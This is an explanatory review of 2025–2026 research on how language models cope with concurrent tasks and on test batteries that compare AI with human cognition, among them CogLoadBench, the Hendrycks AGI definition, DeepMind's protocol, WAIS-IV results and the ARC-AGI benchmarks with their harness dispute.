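Ten science questions are all the same kind of task, and a person would probably also find them easier than switching between unrelated tasks. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) instead paired a reasoning problem with a different kind of task. Their benchmark, CogLoadBench, has three kinds of problem: mathematical word problems, chains of facts that the model must connect, and analogies with a hidden rule. For the second task, the model had to remember a sequence of three words, count occurrences of a keyword, or do arithmetic.

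The table gives the average accuracy of five open models, with 4 to 14 billion weights, on the main problem.

| Main problem | No second job | Memory | Counting | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 88.3% | 88.5% | 82.2% | 85.1% |
| Chains of facts | 97.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 94.3% |
| Analogies | 45.0% | 38.5% | 40.8% | 38.6% |

Keeping three words in memory made no real difference to mathematics scores, but counting lowered them by 6.1 points. The analogies were the hardest problems, and each of the three extra tasks lowered scores on them. The grouped questions showed a similar pattern, in that a model could more easily handle something extra alongside tasks it already did well.

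When Gupta and colleagues mixed up the sentences of several mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%, although the prompt still contained everything the models needed. A disorganized prompt can therefore reduce a small model's accuracy several times as much as adding a second task.

These accuracy figures cover only the main problem. A model could score well by neglecting the second task, so accuracy may drop more than the table shows when a model does both properly. For this reason, psychologists normally measure performance on both tasks in a dual-task experiment.

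Gupta and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to office work, asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. When the same prompt also included questions about other documents, the models' average score on the original question fell for both kinds of document. The two commercial models are about a year old, but the experiment extends the finding beyond small models and artificial puzzles.

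An added instruction can also act as a second task. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models (OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B) questions with and without a formatting rule, such as writing everything in capital letters or ending with a postscript. The rule changed accuracy by less than a point on trivia questions, but lowered it by 3 to 11 points on multiple-choice reasoning questions and single arithmetic problems. The scoring may have added to the loss on arithmetic, because the program takes the last number in a response as the answer, and a required postscript might contain another number.

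Mittal highlights a much more dramatic result, a fall in o4-mini's arithmetic accuracy from 93% on one problem without a formatting rule to 27% on three chained problems with a rule. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule, because the number of problems also changed. On one problem, accuracy fell from 93.3% without a rule to 85.9% with one. On five problems with a rule, accuracy was 53.7%, higher than on three, which increased load alone would not explain.

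### Remembering an instruction while doing something else

Mittal mainly asks the reverse question, whether a model still follows a formatting rule when it has other work to do. Psychologists call remembering to do something later, such as posting a letter on the way home, prospective memory. People are more likely to forget when the intervening task is demanding. A language model's instruction stays in its context window, so missing text can't explain a failure to follow it.

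Mittal started with 90 prompts that each ask for a piece of writing and impose a formatting rule, then added trivia, multiple-choice, arithmetic or summarization tasks. The three models followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time when given only the writing task, and 67% to 72% of the time when given five arithmetic problems as well. Mittal reports declines of 2% to 21% across all conditions in the summary, but the declines in the detailed results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points.

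How often models obeyed a rule depended heavily on its type. They almost always obeyed rules to avoid commas or certain words. They more often broke rules about the end of the response, perhaps because these apply only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else. The figures for each type are rough because each was tested with only six prompts.

Some of these failures may not be due to forgetting. In one example, o4-mini was told to write a rap song that finished with the word "Peace!", with nothing after it, and then to summarize a news article. It ended the song with "Peace!" and wrote the summary underneath. The checking program counted this as a failure because the whole response did not end with "Peace!". Many people would have read the instruction as applying to the song and done the same.

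A similar problem affects a prompt that asks for exactly three dog names in bullet points and then poses an arithmetic problem. o4-mini gave three names but also set out its arithmetic as a list, so the program counted seven items. Mittal read 187 cases in which a model did the added task correctly but broke a rule it had previously followed. In the two most common patterns, which made up 106 cases, the model followed the rule in one part of the response but not in the next. For at least some of these cases, whether the model broke the rule depends on how much of the response the rule was meant to cover.

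Mittal then tried a prompt that states the rule prominently at the start and ends with a reminder to follow it. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this version also removed the original writing task, which left the model with less to do and made clear that the rule applied to the whole response. With one arithmetic problem, responses averaged 317 tokens instead of 624.

A separate part of the study isolates the reminder's effect better by comparing prompts that differ only in whether they include it. These prompts contained one to five formatting rules and up to three arithmetic problems. The reminder raised average compliance by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek, but lowered compliance in some conditions. Most of the recovery to 90–100% may therefore have come from the simpler prompt rather than the reminder.

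### How many instructions a model can follow

The same part of the study also measured the effect of adding instructions. The table gives the percentage of responses that obeyed every formatting rule, with no arithmetic problems and with three.

| Formatting rules | o4-mini, no arithmetic | o4-mini, three problems | DeepSeek, no arithmetic | DeepSeek, three problems | Llama, no arithmetic | Llama, three problems |
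|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 85% | 85% | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 97% | 62% | 100% | 70% | 95% | 85% |
| 5 | 55% | 33% | 65% | 65% | 95% | 75% |

Unlike the scores for grouped science questions, these percentages count only responses that get everything right, so they would fall as more rules were added even if the error rate per rule stayed the same. But this accumulation of errors doesn't seem to explain all of o4-mini's fall. Without arithmetic, it followed three rules at once in 97% of responses. At the same error rate per rule, it should have followed five in about 96%, but it did so in only 55%. Either it became worse at following each rule, or the rules conflicted. Mittal found some evidence of conflict in a separate comparison. In all three models, compliance was 15 to 22 points lower when a prompt set both a word limit and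 an exact number of bullet points than for the average pair of rules.

Each percentage in the table is based on about 20 prompts, so one response can change it by five points, but the differences between models are still large. When there was no arithmetic to do, Llama followed all five rules in 95% of responses, so five is not a general limit on the number of instructions a language model can follow. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026, and a current model might only begin to fail with much longer lists of instructions.

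### People under the same load

Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, gave language models and a small group of people the same two tasks. They inserted sums between the words of a sentence, so that it began "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". Participants had to solve the sums and then answer a yes-or-no question about the sentence.

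Emura and Sugawara tested whether language models, like people who are short of attention, tend to read an absurd sentence as the sensible one it resembles. Some of the sentences made sense, such as one about a bartender blending a cocktail, and others reversed the roles, so that the cocktail blended the bartender. The models saw sentences in three conditions: alone, with sums to ignore, and with sums to solve. Comparing the last two separates the effect of doing a second task from the effect of reading a cluttered sentence.

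The people in the study correctly judged 95% of the sensible sentences and 92% of the absurd ones when there were no sums. With sums to ignore, they scored 88% and 84%. When they also had to solve the sums, they scored 82% and 75%. Roughly half of the total drop came from the presence of the sums, and solving them lowered scores by another 6 points on sensible sentences and 9 on absurd ones.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accuracy in every condition. They made slightly more mistakes on absurd sentences when they had to solve the sums, but the effect was much smaller than in people. GPT-4o showed the same pattern with larger drops in accuracy. For the other four models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3, accuracy generally fell about as much when they ignored the sums as when they solved them, which suggests that the extra text in the prompt caused most of the drop.

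On this task, at least two models had a smaller dual-task cost than the people did. But the human sample was small. Emura and Sugawara recruited 33 native English speakers with university degrees and kept data from only the 14 who met their accuracy criteria. They ran no statistical tests on the human results. People also got only one-digit sums because longer ones were too hard, while the models got sums with numbers of up to 30 digits. o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o made most of their mistakes on the longest sums.

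The procedure also suits language models because they don't have to work on both tasks at the same moment. They can solve all the sums first and then return to the sentence, which is still in the context window. Reasoning tokens also let o3-mini and o4-mini store intermediate results. A person with pencil and paper might likewise do better than one who has to remember the sentence.

Emura and Sugawara regard their study as a first step and warn against drawing conclusions from human comparisons before the method is well established. Gupta and colleagues took their types of load from research on people but left a matched human study to future work. Mittal draws on findings about human prospective memory but tested no people. The team that tested Opus 5 also tested no people, so it is unknown how much accuracy a scientist would lose by answering ten graduate-level questions in one sitting instead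 of ten separate ones.

Opus 5 is also the only 2026 frontier model in these experiments. The team tested it on one set of science questions, at medium reasoning effort. All the tasks were in text, and the model received them all before it started to write. The experiments therefore didn't test the harder case in which a new task arrives while the model is busy, such as when a lorry pulls into the loading bay halfway through a translation.

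## Test batteries that compare AI with human cognitive abilities

The concurrency experiments mostly used tasks that a model could already do, so they provide little evidence of how many human abilities one system has. Researchers study that question with test batteries, sets of short tests that each target a different ability. A psychologist who gives a battery to a patient compares each score with those of a large sample of people and reads the results together as a profile. For example, the patient might be well above average at defining words but well below average at mentally rotating shapes.

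A test battery for AI follows the same logic as one for humans, but it is easier to get wrong. If the designers choose the tests after seeing what models are good at, the models' ability profiles will look better than they should. Without human scores on the same tests, the designers can rank models but can't tell which are at human level. And if the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may only reflect memorized answers.

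### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known battery of this kind. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over more than a century through factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at one kind of number puzzle are usually good at another, both puzzles may draw on a common ability.

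The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture for a detail, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives a standard list of 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities and used ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

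| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | state the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | compare two short tunes | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
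| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy out a passage in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

This is a jagged profile, with some abilities at or above human level and others far below it. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. Neither model got any points for long-term memory storage, which means retaining new information, such as the name of someone the user introduced yesterday. Both also scored zero out of four for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts), which is part of the retrieval domain. GPT-5 lost three points in reasoning, including one for adaptation, which requires working out a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback alone.

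GPT-5's total of 57% is the share of available points it earned, not a percentile based on a sample of people who took the same tests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this from merely having a college degree, so many graduates would presumably score lower. The marks are coarse because many abilities are worth only one or two points, and graders decide by hand whether a model has them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect other people to reach their own estimates.

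Using an established theory limits how far the designers can favour AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an appraisal of several definitions of AGI, counts it as a strength that psychologists fixed the theory's structure in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling at a convenient subset. It also notes that breadth here means covering the listed domains, not coping with unfamiliar conditions.

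No official score for a 2026 model seems to exist. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for their definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also relies on the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published. The 57% figure therefore describes a model from August 2025. In their paper, they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, mainly because of problems with hallucination, memory and spatial understanding.

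### What an average hides

A system that scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth averages 81%, which sounds close to human level even if the tenth domain is memory and the system forgets every conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90% but nothing for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the score for each domain along with the total.

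Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the average instead, an idea he also summarised in a forum post. He uses the generalised mean, which has an exponent p that controls how far a strong domain can make up for a weak one. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀, it is

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores and is zero if any score is zero.

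| Domain scores | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Nine at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| Nine at 90%, one at zero | 81% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati calculates the mean at every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. For GPT-5, he starts from a total of 58%, one point above the published figure, and gets 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and almost zero at p = −0.5 and p = −1. The average over the whole range is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

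One of GPT-5's scores is zero, so the geometric mean of its actual scores should be zero, not 16%. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a small positive value, or floor, and the result depends heavily on the size of that floor. With the scores in the table above, a floor of one millionth of full marks gives a geometric mean of about 15%, while one billionth gives 8% and 1% gives 39%.

The headline figure of 24% has the same weakness, because it is too sensitive to a difference that nobody measured. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of zero, its ordinary average would have risen by 0.1 percentage points, but its coherence score would have risen from about 23% to about 36%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, each worth 10% of a domain, so their scoring can't distinguish 1% from zero.

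Fourati defends the lower figure by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. But this closeness means little, because one number is a percentage of puzzles solved and the other is an average over ten abilities. The puzzles also don't test whether a model remembers earlier conversations, and failure to do so is the main reason for the low coherence score.

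His argument that abilities depend on one another is stronger. People with poor working memory often reason less well, and a machine's weakest part can limit the whole. But how much a missing ability matters depends on the job. An assistant with no lasting memory can translate a letter well, though it would struggle to manage a six-month building project. No single exponent suits both jobs, so the profile is more useful than either average.

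Researchers also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Developers can make up for missing memory by putting old documents into a long context window or letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they take a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would judge memory by how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. An assistant that reads its own notes before each conversation might therefore do well on DeepMind's memory test but get little credit from Hendrycks and colleagues.

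### DeepMind's protocol

Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, for leaving out parts of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Eight of the ten faculties in their own taxonomy are basic building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
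- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several basic faculties. This list emphasizes metacognition and attention much more than the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues do.

The protocol has three stages. Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty that vary in format and in difficulty for people. The questions should stay private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of these adults the system outperforms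 on each faculty.

A system that scored above the sample's median on all ten faculties would achieve more than a typical person does. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would score above the median on all of them (0.5¹⁰). The real proportion would be higher, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it would still be far below half.

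Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with profiles of three hypothetical systems. One has clear weaknesses, one scores above the human median on every ability, and one outperforms everyone in the human sample. They couldn't produce real profiles because many of the abilities lacked good private tests, especially metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

To fill some of these gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a contest in March 2026 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions, with results due on 1 June. The winning tests would supply only the first stage of the protocol. Nobody appears to have published a profile of a real system produced using all three stages.

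The closest recent results come from *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), which uses a different method to estimate the abilities of several AI systems on eight dimensions. Two Gemini 3 models from Google had the highest overall estimates, but the systems had broadly similar relative strengths and weaknesses. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest dimensions. Planning actions, working out how to use things to reach a goal, and object permanence (understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight) were among the weakest. These estimates are on a statistical scale and are not percentiles of a human sample, so a strong dimension isn't necessarily at human level.

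### An intelligence test for people and a harder one for models

Another approach is to give models a test that already has human norms. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, used the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS-IV), which clinicians use to measure IQ. They turned 11 of its subtests into text or image prompts for six models from 2024, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. They had to leave out subtests that require drawing or handling objects, so they couldn't calculate a score for processing speed.

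The WAIS-IV sets the human average for each group of subtests at 100, with a standard deviation of 15. On working memory, which includes repeating strings of digits and doing mental arithmetic, the six models scored between 139 and 150, above the 99th percentile. On verbal comprehension, five models scored at least 136, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 114, the 82nd percentile. On perceptual reasoning, which uses visual puzzles, five models scored between 50 and 58, below the 1st percentile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81, the 10th percentile.

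The test can't measure differences in ability beyond either end of its scale. All six models got the top score of 19 for repeating digits, because the test stops at nine digits. A model that could repeat a thousand would get the same score. All six also got the lowest score, 1, for spotting what is missing from a picture. A model that was close to scoring higher would get the same score as one that could not do the task at all.

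The working-memory scores may also mean something different for a language model, which still has the digits in its context window when it answers and doesn't have to remember them as a person does. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that models and people use the same mechanisms for these tasks, even when their scores match.

To avoid these ceiling and floor effects, they built the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) Benchmark, a set of 428 new questions in nine subtests. Its working-memory questions use sequences of up to 1,600 items. Two subtests pose the same kind of algebra problem about balanced scales, one in words and the other in pictures. The table gives the accuracy of three of the six Gemini models they tested.

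| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Algebra in words | 46.2% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Matching a number sequence | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Reversing a number sequence | 38.9% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Sorting numbers | 61.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting numbers and letters | 50.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
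| Algebra in pictures | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models have a built-in bias towards language and that scaling alone may not overcome it. Their data fit this conclusion up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 20 points higher on algebra in words than on the same kind of algebra in pictures. But Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of 39 questions right in both formats. Models improved more slowly at finding missing parts of pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 10 of 49 wrong. The weakness in vision is real but shrinking, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit in how the models work. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also allow that a shortage of visual training data could explain the weakness.

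The new benchmark lacks human norms, which were the main advantage of the old one. Its designers calibrated it against other models, so a score of 80% on visual patterns may be above or below an average adult's. Parts of the test are also too easy for current models. Gemini 3.1 Pro has perfect scores on all four working-memory subtests, and even the weakest model did about as well on rare words as on common ones. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues say the current questions probably won't detect improvements in future models. Most of them work at Google, although they found similarly uneven progress on visual tasks in OpenAI's models, up to GPT-5.4.

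### A general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or g, explains this pattern. Researchers have since looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests.

Researchers measure the strength of a general factor by how much of the variation in test scores the best single number for each model can account for. With five tests, that share would range from 20% if the tests were completely unrelated to 100% if models' scores on all five always rose and fell in proportion. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50%, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

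The figures for models are higher. Ilić and Gignac found 66% for 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science.

Test scores do not show that AI has more general intelligence than people do. Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical summary of how test scores vary together from g as a mental capacity that causes them to do so. Psychologists disagree about whether such a capacity exists even in people. Godfrey Thomson argued that g could arise simply because each test draws on many small mental processes and any two tests share some of them.

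There are further reasons to doubt that correlated scores across AI models reflect a shared underlying ability. People in a psychological study are a sample from a population, whereas developers build each model to improve on earlier ones. Suppose one team at a company works on mathematics and another on translation, and both make progress every year. Later models will then be better at both, so the scores will be strongly correlated across models even if the two abilities have nothing in common inside the network. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, and developers work to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks.

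Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests were too similar and lacked spatial tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets the strong factor as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing, which supports testing more basic and distinct abilities.

Krakauer also reports that the factor weakened as companies began to release models specialised in reasoning. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a change. With so few models, the largest component must account for at least a third of the variation, whatever the scores are.

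A strong general factor is also compatible with a jagged profile, because the factor describes how scores vary across models, while the profile compares one model with people. If every model were very good at vocabulary and poor at mazes, and the better models were slightly better at both, the factor would be strong even though every profile was jagged. Knowing that a new model leads on mathematics and coding would help predict its rank on mazes, but not whether it could solve them as well as a ten-year-old.

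### Several abilities, tested one at a time

If the question is about breadth, results from these batteries contradict the claim that an AI system can do only one thing at human level. By 2024, single models scored above the 98th percentile of people on both verbal and working-memory tests. GPT-5 got full marks in two of the ten domains tested by Hendrycks and colleagues and nearly full marks in a third. Some of these scores may overstate the underlying ability, but a narrow system such as a chess engine could not have produced any of them.

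No one has yet shown that an AI system matches people across most or all cognitive abilities. GPT-5, from 2025, is the latest model with published scores in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains, and it fell well short. The 2026 models did much better on visual tests, but without human norms nobody can tell how many of the remaining gaps they have closed. A battery of short tests also covers only part of what people do at work. Burnell and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how a weakness in each faculty affects real tasks.

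Few tests in these batteries isolate a single ability, so the results give some evidence of how well a model combines abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that following a film requires hearing, vision and working memory together. But if a model fails such a test, the score alone doesn't show whether it lacks one of the abilities or has them all and can't combine them.

These test batteries provide much less evidence about whether a system can do several tasks at once. Test-takers give each subtest their full attention, so a system could get every digit sequence and every visual puzzle right and still lose track of the digits if it had to do both together. The human norms don't measure this either, since people also take the WAIS-IV one subtest at a time. DeepMind's taxonomy includes attention capacity, the amount of information a system can focus on at once, and cognitive flexibility,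 which includes switching between tasks. Both abilities are relevant, but a test of either alone would not measure how much worse a system does at two particular tasks when it does them together.

One item in the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, the dual n-back test, does require tracking two things at once. The test-taker follows a series of images and a series of sounds, and has to respond whenever an image or a sound matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The test belongs to a part of the working-memory domain worth 2 of the battery's 100 points, and GPT-5 scored 1 point on that part.

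## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained thousands of similar questions. In 2019 François Chollet, then at Google, argued that such scores are poor evidence of intelligence and that researchers should measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Its successors, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, are among the best-known tests of how AI handles unfamiliar tasks.

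### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues roughly as follows:

1. People infer intelligence from skill because of how humans acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and could have learned many other things in the same way.
2. A machine can become skilled without that general ability. Its developers can build in knowledge of the task or train it on practically unlimited data, and so "buy" as much skill as they want.
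3. High skill at a task therefore doesn't show that a machine could cope with a different one. The intelligence behind a chess program may belong entirely to its programmers.
4. A measure of intelligence should take into account what a system knew at the start and how much experience it needed. What matters is how efficiently it turns these into skill at new tasks, across a wide range of tasks.

Suppose two systems play a card game equally well, one after 50 practice games and the other after 50 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the quick learner much higher. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a similar point by comparing self-driving systems with learner drivers.

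Chollet accepts that users can judge a system by its performance, however it acquired its skill, when their only aim is to get a specified task done. Someone who wants a letter translated has no reason to care how many letters the model saw in training. But Chollet thinks performance is the wrong measure when a system has to handle situations its designers didn't plan for, or when people want to use it for other tasks. How much this matters in practice depends on how much of people's work is unfamiliar to the system. If training data covered nearly everything users ask for, skill gained from that data would be almost as useful to them as general intelligence.

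*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, questions his definition of intelligence. It accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence is only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that because Chollet's tests use one class of abstract puzzle, a high score may only show an aptitude for that class.

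### Finding the rule from a few examples

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and every puzzle has a different rule. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as what an object is and how shapes can move.

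A made-up puzzle might have three examples. In the first, the input contains a red shape of seven cells and a blue shape of four, and the output contains only the red shape, moved to the bottom edge. The rule could be to keep either the red shape or the largest one. In the second example, a red shape of three cells disappears and a green shape of six drops to the bottom, so the rule is probably to keep the largest shape and let it fall. The third input also has a single grey cell in one corner. Its largest shape, which is yellow, moves to the top edge and everything else disappears, so the grey cell seems to reverse the direction.

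If the test grid contains a blue shape of eight cells, a red shape of five and a grey cell in the corner, the answer is the blue shape alone at the top edge. ARC-AGI-2 has more puzzles of this kind, which involve several steps or symbols whose meaning the solver must work out. People take about five minutes on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1.

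The tests' designers say that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. A typical person who tried the whole set would probably miss some.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, scored 37.6%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, and several models had reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

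Some of this skill may also come from training on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, suggests that developers' training data included so many of them that models hardly needed to adapt to new ones. ARC puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the test. This suggests that the model's training data covered the ARC format, but it doesn't show that the data included the private puzzles used for scoring.

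A small specialised model gives clearer evidence that a good score doesn't require general ability. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the IT company Cognizant, describes a network with 75 million weights that learned only from ARC data. In about four hours of training and testing on one processor, it solved roughly 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

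### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles of earlier versions with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The prompt for AI models says only that they are playing a game and should try to win.

One game, tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer might press a key, see one block move, and conclude that they control it. They would then have to find out what the other shapes do and what ends the level. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player who finishes the first level by luck will probably get stuck.

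The score compares how many actions an AI system and a person need on first meeting a game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle as the human baseline. If that person needed h actions and the AI system needed a, the system's credit for the level is

S = (h/a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that also needs 10 gets 100%, one that needs 12 gets 69%, and one that needs 20 gets 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error more heavily. Later levels also have more weight. In a game with five levels, a system that matches the baseline on the first three and then fails gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

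A system that scores 50% might therefore have won every game, but inefficiently. The baseline is also higher than an average player's performance, because people who gave up on a level don't count towards it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

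Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. This way of counting fits Chollet's interest in how much experience a learner needs, but it leaves out how much computation the model uses.

People see the game as coloured shapes, while models usually read it as a grid of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. The foundation's own paper disputes that perception is the limiting factor. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by Duke University researchers, so it could evidently read the grid. In another game, it scored zero with and without the harness.

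### The dispute over the harness

At launch, Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.5%. ARC Prize gave every model the same simple harness without tools because it wanted to measure the models, not the skill of the people who built software around them.

By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%. OpenAI objected that the harness made the model forget. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold at most 42 full grids.

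OpenAI changed the harness to keep Sol's private reasoning from one action to the next and to use compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because those games are easier and developers can study them. But OpenAI used the same model and games for both runs, so the comparison is still good evidence that the original harness was lowering Sol's score.

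ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep during a game. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, using features that the model's own developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

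| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did better with reasoning off than it did at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The adapter should have little reasoning to preserve when reasoning is off, so most of the gain in that row probably comes from how the adapter keeps the record of play.

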